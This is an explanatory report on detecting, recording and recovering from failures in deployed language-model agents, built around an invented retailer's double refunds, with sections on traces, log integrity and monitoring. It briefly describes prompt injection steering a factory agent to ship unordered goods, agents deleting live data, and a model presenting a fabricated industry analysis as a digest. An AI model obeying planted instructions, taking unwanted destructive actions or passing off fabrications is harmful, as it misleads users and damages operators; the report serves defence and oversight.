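# Detecting, Triaging and Recovering from Failures in Deployed Language-Model Systems

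## How deployed language-model systems fail, and what a response has to achieve

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Companies build such models into customer service, programming tools and office software. These products can fail even when every machine involved runs normally. A reply may arrive on time and read well but be wrong, or the system may complete an action that nobody wanted. Incident response is the organised work of noticing such failures, stopping the harm, finding the cause and repairing the damage. The practice comes largely from computer security, and much of it also applies to language-model systems.

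A failure is an output or action that departs from what the system's operators intended, whether or not anyone has noticed. An incident is a failure, or a group of related failures, serious enough that someone takes charge of the response. Usually one company, the provider, supplies the model, and another, the deployer, runs the product built around it. The deployer often can't inspect the model's internals and has no say in when the provider changes them.

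### The parts of a deployed system

An invented retailer has a support agent, built around a language model, that handles 40,000 conversations a day. The prompt is the text that the model receives, including standing instructions on refund policy and tone, followed by the customer's message. Retrieval is a search step that fetches documents, such as the current returns policy, and adds them to the prompt. Tools are functions that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. The retailer's agent has tools to look up an order, issue a refund, send an email and write a customer note. These notes serve as the agent's memory, the material that carries over from one conversation to the next. The harness is the software that assembles the prompt, passes on the tool requests and determines when the agent stops.

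An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to act. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one turn of the loop as S → Y → A → O → S′. The harness builds a prompt from the current state S, which includes the goal, the conversation, retrieved material, available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model generates an output Y, the harness parses Y into an action A, and the outside world returns an observation O. All of this goes into the next state S′, so an error in one turn becomes part of the input to the next. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that a misread instruction at the first step may surface only at the end of a run, and that runs on software tasks often exceed 40 steps. They argue that many agent failures are visible only in the trace, the ordered record of the run.

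### Why the same input can give different outputs

The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the decoder is to pick lower-scoring tokens. At temperature zero the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, so the same prompt should in principle produce identical text every time.

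In practice, the same prompt can still yield one token sequence when a server processes it alone and another when it shares a batch with other requests, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. On fast servers, the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch, and when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, a last-digit difference can change which one is selected. Rounding alone would not cause this. In a test in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a graphics processor multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times and returns bit-identical results every time.

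Runs can also differ because of the system around the model. Retrieval may return a newer document, a timeout may send the harness down a fallback path, or the order database may have changed since the last run. Fixing the random seed controls none of these. In Hydari and Iqbal's support example, the same customer message leads one run to ask a clarifying question, another to check the account and a third to recommend escalation to a human. A responder can therefore conclude very little from one clean re-run. If a conversation has an even chance of going wrong each time, three re-runs in a row will all be clean one time in eight even if nothing has been repaired.

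### Five kinds of failure

The first kind of failure is a drop in quality after a change, and its start is the hardest to pinpoint. The change may be the deployer's own release or a silent update by the provider, and AI providers have published postmortems of such drops in their own services. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of 22 incidents in one personal-assistant agent, describes a small case. A newly shipped component looked for a registry file in three places, but in production the file was somewhere else. The component fell back to a cruder, unfiltered mode for five days. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the entry.

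Wrong or harmful output causes damage through the text itself. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) attributes the fault to the surrounding system, where no component checked the chatbot's claims against the live policy.

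An unwanted action changes something in the world. For example, after a new release, the invented retailer's agent pays some refunds twice, though its messages to the customers may contain no errors. Real agents have deleted live data.

In a compromise, an attacker steers the system, usually through prompt injection. The attacker words an input so that the model follows it as an instruction, or hides the instruction in a document that the model will read. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a factory's planning agent reads an external report containing a planted command, and the warehouse line starts up in the middle of the night to ship goods that nobody ordered. This is also an unwanted action, so the kinds of failure overlap, but we treat compromise separately because an attacker will adapt to whatever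 the defenders do first.

The last kind of failure, outage or runaway cost, is the most familiar from other software. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one customer whose workload overloaded a Microsoft service until engineers throttled it. Agents can also run up costs when they misread a task and loop endlessly, because each iteration incurs a charge for another model call.

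### What ordinary monitoring catches

Most software teams monitor the share of requests that end in an error and the time a reply takes. *FailureAtlas* (2026) distinguishes loud failures, which produce error codes, crashes or failed health checks, from silent ones, which return a success code and pass every health check even though the task has gone wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction between operational monitoring, which measures whether the infrastructure maintains its service, and functionality monitoring, which measures whether the system still works as intended.

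Monitoring error rates and latency reliably catches only one of the five kinds of failure, outages. It catches runaway cost if the extra load slows replies or hits a rate limit, but a loop of quick, successful calls looks like healthy traffic. It misses lower quality, wrong output and unwanted actions. It also misses most compromises, because a manipulated agent's tool calls succeed like any others.

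It is harder to say how often failures are silent. Bajaj counts 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and leans on court documents and regulatory filings, and Bajaj's definition of an AI failure is broad enough to include the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which dates from 1999. Chen and colleagues used a much larger dataset, Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Of the high-severity generative-AI incidents, 14.5% involved invalid output returned without an error. Part of the gap in human reporting reflects immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and their monitors were far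 less varied than those of other services. In Wu's system, a person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the 4,286 unit tests mostly kept passing.

In another failure Wu found, a logging bug had saved an error page where the agent expected news. The model turned the page into a confident industry analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest. This is worse than silence, because a reader who would have noticed a missing digest has no reason to question one that arrives. Wu calls the pattern "fail-plausible".

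The invented retailer's failure is silent. The faulty release affects 0.8% of conversations, or 320 a day, and raises their failure rate from 2% to 50%. That makes about 160 wrong refunds a day at $45 each, a daily loss of $7,200. Each refund registers as a success, and reply times do not change. If the other conversations keep failing at 2%, the overall failure rate rises only from 2.0% to about 2.4%. The failures in Wu's incidents stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. At the retailer, 13 hours would cost about $3,900 and 60 days would cost $432,000.

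### The response cycle, and what carries over

In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) set out the incident response cycle that most organisations use as their reference. They divide the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous preparation, which involves setting policy and authority, knowing what the organisation runs and what could go wrong with it, and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover deal with the incident itself. In this cycle, organisations apply lessons to all six functions as soon as they learn them, even while the incident is still open.

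The previous revision, from 2012, arranged four phases in a circle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Many people still work from that circle, and the new guide lets organisations use whichever model suits them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the six functions to AI. Under Govern, for instance, a company decides who may put new model weights into production, and under Identify it keeps an inventory of its models, datasets and prompts.

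The guide's definition of an incident is the one part that does not carry over. NIST's definition covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", or that break laws or security policies. Prompt injection fits this definition, but a retailer's own release that pays customers twice, with no intruder involved, fits badly if at all. A security team that applies the definition strictly could decline the case. The AI Safety Institute defines an AI incident more broadly, as behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards, beyond the risk that an organisation or society will tolerate.

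Microsoft, writing from its own response practice, lists several working habits of incident response that still apply unchanged to language-model systems: one person is clearly in command, the team stops the harm before it understands the cause, staff can raise an alarm early without penalty, and the team tells the people affected plainly what it knows and what it only suspects. Nelson and colleagues add that a team should rank incidents by risk rather than handle them in order of arrival. Microsoft drops the old standard of proof, in which a team reproduced the fault with one input and then used the same input to show that the repair worked. The company also warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect.

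### Observable, recoverable, reviewable

A response can end with the system running and still have been a poor one. Three aims give a way to judge it.

A failure is observable if the records show that it happened and in which component. A customer's complaint about receiving two refunds establishes neither until someone can find the conversation and see whether the model asked for two payments or the harness sent one request twice. An observable failure can still go undetected. Bajaj calls blindness to a failure incidental when none of the team's monitors leaves its normal range during the failure, but some monitor the team could build from the available signals would. Blindness is structural when no monitor it could build from those signals would. It was incidental in most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures in Bajaj's collection, so the remedy is a monitor that deployers already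 know how to build.

A failure is recoverable if the team can return both the system's behaviour and the affected data to an acceptable state. This need not be the original state, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A team can easily restore the behaviour without repairing the data. For example, withdrawing the retailer's faulty release restores the system's behaviour, but the duplicate payments and the customer notes that mention them remain.

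A failure is reviewable if someone outside the team can later check the team's account of it against evidence. Nelson and colleagues ask for most of what such a check requires: the sequence of events, the assets involved in each, and records of both the incident and the investigation whose integrity and origin the team has preserved. Logs that the responders can edit, or that expire after a week, may be enough to fix a fault without letting an outsider verify the responders' account.

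### Four positions a deployer can be in

The AI Safety Institute published a related scheme in January 2026 that rates a system on two axes. Observability is how far people can monitor the basis of the system's decisions, its internal state and its data flows in real time. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour as the situation requires. The institute links observability to detection and analysis, and controllability to containment, eradication and recovery. It credits those phases to the third revision of the NIST guide, but that revision presents them as the earlier model. Combining the two axes gives four positions.

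| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Ideal: rapid containment and recovery | Limited control: staff recognise the anomaly but cannot intervene |
| Unobservable | Limited observation: staff can intervene but cannot find the cause, so they do too much | Unmanaged: staff can do neither |

Under limited control, the retailer's staff could see each double refund in the traces but could not disable the refund tool, so the company would lose $7,200 a day until the next release. Under limited observation, the reverse case, staff typically shut down too much. The retailer's staff would know only that money was going missing somewhere, so they would turn off the whole agent, ending service for 40,000 conversations a day to prevent 160 bad payments. The institute's warehouse story illustrates the unmanaged position. The goods are gone by the time anyone notices. The model's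 developer says the model is normal, the company that provides the agent says the command was unexpected, and the inquiry gets no further.

The scheme is conceptual, and its cases are hypothetical. Its axes are less separate than the grid makes them look, since the institute traces needless shutdowns to coarse controls as well as to poor visibility. A team may know that a retrieval database contains personal data and still have to stop everything because it cannot isolate a single file. Controllability also covers both stopping a harm and undoing it, which are different abilities. A retailer that can reliably shut its system down, but has no list of who received the money, cannot begin to recover it.

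## Deciding what to record

A responder can work only with records that existed before anyone noticed the failure, so a team has to decide in advance what to record. This is easier if the team starts from the questions people ask about one bad conversation: what the user saw, what text the model received, what the system did, on whose authority it acted, and which versions were running. A trace can show all of these except the versions, so the team also needs a version manifest, which lists the exact versions that produced an output.

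Most teams don't have to invent a format, because OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common one for monitoring data. The format breaks a run into spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times, a link to the operation that triggered it and a set of named attributes.

OpenTelemetry's attribute names for generative AI are still unsettled. In June, Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the project was moving them to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. The project tells maintainers of older recording libraries to keep the old names unless a user opts in to the new ones, so two libraries in one system may use different names for the same thing.

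### The fields of a trace

The record of what the user saw should contain the text that appeared on the screen, the time, and whether delivery succeeded. OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the messages the model returned. These can differ from the displayed text if a filter removes a sentence or the harness inserts a template, so the deployer needs to record both.

For each model call, the trace should hold the complete input: standing instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, customer notes and tool definitions. The harness assembles this input anew for every call, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. For each retrieved document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* calls for little more than an identifier and a relevance score. If someone edits the returns policy the next day, its identifier will lead to text that the model never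 received. The trace should therefore also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the document's contents, so that the edit can be detected. Each customer note should include the identifier of the conversation that produced it, because notes can spread an error from one conversation to another.

The basic fields for each tool call are the tool's name, its arguments, its result and an identifier linking the call to the model output that requested it. Later repair is much easier if the record also includes the outside system's own reference, such as a payment number, and the previous value of anything the agent overwrote.

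A refund can go through even though nobody had the authority to issue it. The trace should therefore record the customer, how the system verified their identity, the account whose credentials the tool used, the rule that allowed the payment, and any employee who approved it. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the attribute list in the project's main documentation, has no field for authority, so a deployer that relies on it has to add its own.

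The default settings record too little to answer most of these questions. Instructions and messages are sensitive and often large, so OpenTelemetry advises against capturing them unless the user opts in. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. A team that installs a library and changes nothing gets mainly model names, timings, token counts, tool names and error codes. The retailer would learn that its refund tool ran, but not which order it refunded or how much. Libraries may also depart from the specification, a problem that a Datadog engineer discussed in a conference talk. A team should read a few raw traces before relying on them.

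### The version manifest

OpenTelemetry's attributes cover part of a manifest. The right-hand column lists what a deployer would still have to add.

| Component | OpenTelemetry attribute | Still to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name requested, name returned | Dated version, if the provider offers one |
| Prompt | Prompt name; full instructions if opted in | Version number or hash |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, output limit and others | Values left to the provider's defaults |
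| Tools | Tool name; definitions if opted in | Version of the code behind each tool |
| Search index | Data source identifier | Date or number of the index build |
| Harness | Agent version | Code version, feature switches, server pool |

If the model name in the response differs from the one requested, the provider may have substituted another model. If the provider changes a model but keeps its name, comparing the names won't detect the change. The provider attribute can also mislead, because it identifies the style of interface, and many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format for models from other companies.

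Every output needs a manifest. During a gradual release, old and new versions serve customers side by side, so the time of a conversation does not show which version handled it. The retailer can store each distinct manifest once and attach a short identifier to every span. In 2026, OpenTelemetry's specification added a suitable mechanism, which lets a program set an attribute once so that every record within a given scope inherits it. Datadog noted in June that the software libraries had not yet adopted it.

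### One conversation, annotated

The table condenses a trace from the invented retailer. The conversation ran under manifest m-58, the new release, and was already long when the customer asked for a refund.

| Step | Record | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verified customer requests a refund for order 5518, $45 | Establishes who asked, and for what |
| 2 | Retrieval returns the returns policy, version 12 | The policy allows the refund |
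| 3 | Model call: 7,900 tokens in; output requests a $45 refund, call r-1 | A correct request |
| 4 | Refund tool, call r-1: agent's service account, rule "up to $100 without approval"; success, payment p-901 | The customer has the money |
| 5 | Model call: 6,100 tokens in, without the result of r-1; output requests a $45 refund, call r-2 | The model has no sign of the first payment |
| 6 | Refund tool, call r-2: same account and rule; success, payment p-902 | The duplicate |
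| 7 | Model call: input includes the result of r-2; output confirms a $45 refund | The customer sees nothing odd |
| 8 | Customer note: "Refunded $45 for order 5518" | One of two payments |

The input at step 5 shows that the harness had dropped the result of the first refund. If only outputs were logged, a responder would see the model request the same refund twice and reasonably blame the model. The token counts also hint at the problem, because the input shrank while the conversation grew. A responder can't tell from the trace why the harness dropped the result, or whether the model would have stopped at one refund if it had received the result, but a replay can test the second.

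The agent's own summary, the note at step 8, would not have shown the duplicate. The model generates a summary from whatever text the harness supplied, so the summary has the same gaps. It can also contain fabrications, such as the industry analysis that Wu's system generated from an error page. An attacker who steers the agent can also steer its summaries. Summaries help a responder find one conversation among thousands, but the responder needs the trace as evidence of what happened.

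### Do fuller records help diagnosis?

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how much the extra fields help. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, TraceElephant. The researchers ran three agent systems on question-answering, web and programming tasks, and kept the 220 of 380 runs that failed. Software placed between the agents and the model captured every request, response and tool interaction. Experts then marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest one at which failure became inevitable. A language model that could navigate the trace then tried to identify both, with some of the fields hidden.

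| Fields available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Inputs and outputs, no metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Metadata and outputs, no inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Metadata here means the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design. Full traces raised the model's accuracy at picking the decisive step from 17% to 30%, a relative gain of 76.5%, but it still picked the wrong step in most traces. It also had the correct answer to the task, which a responder often lacks. Without that answer, its accuracy on full traces fell to 26%. The experts' initial agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

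Logs of the agents' reasoning do not replace a record of each call's inputs. Chen and colleagues note that the output-only logs in an earlier benchmark, Who&When, may include reasoning but lack the prompt, history and tool results that each call received. They judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the benchmark's 184 failures.

The layout of a trace matters less than what it records, because software can rearrange a complete record later. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) grouped consecutive steps by agent in part of the Who&When benchmark. With this grouping, Sonnet-4's accuracy at identifying the decisive step rose from 20.63% to 48.41%, while the newer Opus-5's rose only from 46.40% to 48.80%.

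The second benchmark, *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026), tests whether telemetry that reveals a failure also reveals where it began. It uses 312 generated traces of simulated workflows that each update one record, such as an order. In 216 of them, one component selects a reference to the wrong record. The error stays hidden until a later step follows the reference and updates that record. A final check then finds the mismatch. Each faulty trace is paired with another that has the same symptoms but a different origin.

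Five models examined these traces. With every field visible, they detected nearly all the failures and named the exact origin in 33.8% to 97.2% of the faulty traces, depending on the model. With metadata only, they still detected nearly all the failures, but none found the origin more than 0.5% of the time. In about 98% of their answers, they instead named the mistaken update, which is a symptom.

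Hiding only the reference that the component had chosen cut origin accuracy to zero for every model. This is partly due to the design, because the twins are identical without that reference and no reader could get more than half of them right. Still, evidence about the consequences of a decision cannot replace a record of the decision. A reduced set of fields, covering who acted, what they chose, the source material and the final check, was enough for accuracy of 86.1% to 100%.

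Zhu and Pu also tested an "OpenTelemetry-compatible" view, which did as badly as metadata alone. They built it from a narrow set of fields without the opt-in message content, so the result is evidence against the default settings more than against the conventions. Real failures were harder to diagnose. On 218 TraceElephant traces, the same models named the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases with message content, and in none without it. Incomplete records can also make models overconfident. Two of the five models named a single origin every time when detailed traces fitted two origins equally well, although they had been told to abstain in such cases.

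### Storage volume and sampling

Cost is the usual argument against keeping everything. Suppose the retailer's average conversation takes six model calls, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 250 of output, at four bytes per token. Each call then takes 33 kilobytes, and the six calls take 198. If tool results and metadata add 22 kilobytes, each conversation takes 220 kilobytes, and 40,000 conversations a day take 8.8 gigabytes. Six months of full traces take about 1.6 terabytes.

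Much of this data is repeated. If 5,000 tokens of every input are standing instructions and tool definitions, the retailer writes the same 20 kilobytes 240,000 times a day. Storing that block once and referring to it by its hash removes 4.8 of the 8.8 gigabytes written each day. Even without this deduplication, six months of traces would cost about $32 a month to hold, at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month. A searchable monitoring product might charge a hundred times as much, or $3,200 a month, which is less than half of one day's loss from the double refunds.

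Other systems produce far more data. An agent that makes 40 model calls per run, with 50,000 tokens in each, generates 8 megabytes per run, or 320 gigabytes a day at the same traffic, so its operator may have to record only a sample.

In head sampling, the method that uses the fewest resources, the system decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace. This needs no temporary storage and gives an unbiased sample of ordinary traffic, but it can miss rare failures. At a rate of 1%, the retailer would keep traces for an average of 1.6 of each day's 160 wrong refunds, so it would have no trace for almost every affected customer. On one day in five, it would keep no traces of wrong refunds at all.

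Tail sampling stores each trace until the run ends, when the software applies rules to determine whether to keep it. This can capture every failure that the software recognises, but it requires temporary storage and more complicated machinery. The usual rules keep runs with errors or long delays, so they would miss the retailer's double refunds, which have neither. A better rule keeps every run that moved money or sent an email, plus a random share of the rest for comparison. If one conversation in ten qualifies, keeping all of those and 5% of the others takes about 1.3 gigabytes a day. That sample would include every double refund, but only about one in twenty of the wrong answers that led to no action.

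OpenTelemetry also describes a hook, a small program that can upload the full text of messages to a separate store even when the sampler discards the span. The uploaded text needs its own conversation and manifest identifiers, because a reference stored on a discarded span is lost with it. The retailer can afford full capture, and the strongest argument for keeping less is privacy.

### Retention, redaction and access

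A retention period should be longer than the time a failure can go unnoticed. The longest silent failure in Wu's study lasted 60 days, so a team that deleted its traces after 30 days would have lost those from the first half of the failure. Customers may also dispute a payment months later. But each extra month of stored data adds to what a thief or a careless employee could expose.

Different parts of the record can have different retention limits. The retailer might keep full text for 90 days, and manifests, payment numbers and authority fields for a year. When an incident opens, someone must be able to suspend deletion of the affected records immediately. A copy held by the provider is not a substitute, because the provider sets its own deletion schedule.

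Besides its cost, full capture raises privacy concerns. Customers tell a support agent about illnesses, debts and family quarrels, but they do not share these details to help the retailer debug its system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires, and limits how long a company may keep it in identifiable form. Storing transcripts also creates a risk of leaking them. But restricting data makes failures harder to diagnose. The origin of a failure was almost impossible to find in the redacted traces that Zhu and Pu tested, and privacy controls on engineers' access to conversations slowed Anthropic's investigation of a drop in quality in 2025.

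Diagnosing the refund failure doesn't require full card numbers or passwords, so the harness can remove them before it writes the record. A responder does need to see that two refunds went to the same order. The harness can preserve that link by replacing each name and order number with a consistent code and keeping the key in a separate store. However, automatic redaction misses some personal details. It also makes the recorded input differ from the one the model received, so a replay may not behave the same way.

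For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content separately and putting only a reference to it on the span. The two stores can then have different access rules. Engineers at the retailer could search timings and versions freely, but could open a conversation only for a named incident, with a second person's approval and a record of who read what. The company should also bar other uses, such as marketing. These measures answer most of the objection for an agent that issues refunds, since the company also needs the record to correct the agent's mistakes. The objection remains stronger for a service that discusses health and takes no actions, so its operator may reasonably keep text for a few days or not at all, and accept that some failures will remain unexplained.

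### Keeping the log trustworthy

Append-only storage is the basic protection against edited logs. It lets a program add records, but nobody can alter or delete them before a set date.

A hash chain makes tampering visible because each entry's hash depends on its own contents and on the previous entry's hash. A toy version for three refunds of $45, $45 and $30 starts from 1. For each refund, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount, and keeps the remainder after division by 97.

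| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 | 7 × 1 + 45 = 52 | 52 |
| 2 | $45 | 7 × 52 + 45 = 409 | 21 |
| 3 | $30 | 7 × 21 + 30 = 177 | 80 |

Suppose someone deletes the second refund to hide the duplicate. The last entry now follows hash 52, so its own hash should be the remainder of 7 × 52 + 30 = 394, which is 6. The log still has 80, so a checker can tell that someone has changed it. With this toy formula, it is easy to construct a different entry with the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make this infeasible.

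Someone who controls the whole log can still edit an entry and recompute the hashes that follow, or delete the most recent entries and leave a valid shorter chain. The remedy is to regularly send the latest hash and the entry count somewhere outside that person's control, such as an auditor's account. A chain does not protect against entries that were false when the software wrote them.

The retailer can delete personal data without breaking the chain if it chains only hashes and keeps the text elsewhere. Adding a long random value to each text before hashing it stops anyone from guessing a short message from its hash. When the retention period ends, the retailer deletes the text and the random value, and the chain can still be verified.

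The agent should have no credentials for the log. In the retailer's system, the component that executes tools would write each entry through an account that can only add records. The agent could not delete entries or shorten the retention period, even if an attacker planted an instruction to do so. If an agent can run commands on a server, the system should send its logs off that server immediately, because the agent may be able to reach any file or password there.

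Missing entries are harder to notice than altered ones. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry blog, 2026). Numbering the entries exposes gaps. Comparing the traces with an independent record each day also helps. If the payment company lists 900 refunds and the traces contain 870, either the traces are incomplete or someone is issuing refunds by another route.

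### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, a category the law defines by use, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. For most of these systems, the article does not specify which fields to record, and it does not require complete prompts or replies.

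Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer. Both allow for other periods where EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Under the Act's terms, which differ from those used here, a retailer that builds an agent around another company's model and runs it under its own name would normally be both provider and deployer of that system.

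These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, lists automatic logging among the postponed obligations. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk systems embedded in products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry.

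The retailer's agent probably doesn't count as high-risk. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses, and answering questions about returns resembles none of them. If the retailer let the agent decide which customers may buy on credit, the duties could apply. Data-protection law already applies to the logs in either case, so the retailer needs to set and justify a retention period now.

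## Noticing that something is wrong

A complete trace of a double refund helps only if someone has a reason to open it. Six kinds of signal can prompt someone to look. The one most teams already have, error rates and response times, is the least useful for silent failures. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) observes that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of live output beyond these measures.

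| Signal | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service metrics | Outages, slow replies, some runaway cost | Wrong results that return a success code | Very little |
| Checks on actions | Actions that break a written rule | Wrong text; actions nobody wrote a rule for | Engineering time |
| Reconciliation against business records | Money, stock or bookings that don't add up | Failures that leave no entry elsewhere | Delay, often a day |
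| Fixed test prompts | Changes in the model, prompt or settings | Faults that need conditions the prompts lack | Keeping the prompts current |
| Graded samples of live traffic | Wrong, unhelpful or harmful replies | Rare failures; anything hidden from the grader | Model calls and human labels |
| User reports | Failures nobody anticipated | Failures users don't notice or don't mind | Staff time and delay |

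### Rules and reconciliation

Monitors typically raise an alert when a service metric crosses a threshold. One Microsoft monitor that Chen and colleagues describe raises an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. A lower threshold would catch smaller faults but also wake engineers for more false alarms, adding to triage work. In Microsoft's records, 11.0% of the generative-AI incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported. In other services, 3.8% of the incidents that monitors raised were false alarms.

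The invented retailer's double refunds are easier to catch with a rule than with a quality assessment. Whenever the agent issues a refund, the harness can look up earlier refunds on the same order and raise an alert if the total exceeds what the customer paid. That rule would miss a repeated $45 refund on a $200 order, so a second rule should look for equal refunds issued close together. The two rules would flag nearly every duplicate on the first day without using a language model. They would also flag a customer who returned two identical shirts, so someone would have to check those cases.

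Rules cover only the failures someone has thought of. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested lightweight automatic monitors on failures that arose naturally in agents' runs. A check for whether the task was complete caught all seven runs that had quietly stopped early, but the statistical monitors caught only one of three fabrications. These samples are tiny, but Dubey argues persuasively that the remaining failures are wrong values that look plausible, such as a duplicate $45 refund, and can be detected only by comparing them with something outside the run.

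Reconciliation makes that outside comparison. Each night, the retailer can match the payment company's list of refunds against its own orders and returns. This works even if the harness rule is broken or the trace is missing, because the payment company keeps separate records. But with a nightly job, a full day's losses of $7,200 can build up before anyone notices, and the job can't detect errors that involve no refund, such as the agent giving a customer the wrong returns deadline.

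The checks themselves can fail silently. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and reporting success. In another of Wu's incidents, a message gateway was down for nine hours while three alarms failed, one because a quiet-hours filter silenced even the emergency channel. Wu now tests each new check by deliberately causing the fault it should catch. The retailer could do the same by regularly paying a duplicate refund on a test order.

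### Fixed test prompts

A team can send the same prompts to its system every hour or every day and compare the results. The cheapest version checks only whether the model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each an address where a provider serves a particular model. Each time, they requested one token and the probabilities of the most likely alternatives.

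Those probabilities vary slightly between identical calls, so the researchers compared the averages of adjacent 24-hour windows and reported only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. None of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. Two did not reply and two declined to share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. At the prices the researchers used, hourly monitoring costs 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a 100-question algebra test.

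*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. The paper's method does not need them. It searches for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely next token, so that a small change in the model alters the visible output.

Neither method can show whether a change made the product worse. To find out, the team needs test conversations with known correct outcomes, and it should compare the old and new versions on each conversation. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a test that ignores every prompt on which both versions pass or both fail. If quality has not changed, each remaining prompt should be equally likely to show an improvement or a decline.

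Suppose the retailer has 1,000 test conversations, and a new release lowers the number of passes from 950 to 936. If we treat the two results as unrelated samples, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about 9% of the time, so the drop isn't strong evidence that the release is worse. But suppose that only 30 conversations changed result, of which 22 got worse and 8 got better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 22 or more would get worse only 0.8% of the time, so the decline is probably real. Using this method on large benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues could attribute accuracy drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation.

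This precision applies only to the situations in the test set. The retailer's fault appears when a long conversation includes a refund, so a thousand short questions about delivery times would all pass. Test prompts must also take the same route through the servers as customers' messages, or they may bypass the fault.

### People who read the output

User reports prompted both of the Claude investigations described below, and they preceded OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in 2025. Users try things that no test author imagined. But they report problems that bother them, so a customer who has received $45 twice by mistake has little reason to complain. Attendees at NIST workshops also warned that people either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

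Staff can read the output too. Wu spent 30 minutes a week using the product as a customer would, with no coding allowed, and kept finding more problems this way than the automated checks did. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), the follow-up to Wu's study, tries to automate part of that reading. Its collection has grown to 24 incidents, 16 of which left nothing in the user-facing text for a program to assess. A person may notice that yesterday's digest never arrived, but a grader that runs only when it receives text will miss it.

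### How far model graders agree with people

When text is available, a second language model can score far more of it than staff can read. This grader needs the tool calls as well as the conversation, because the messages can look normal even when the system has issued a refund twice.

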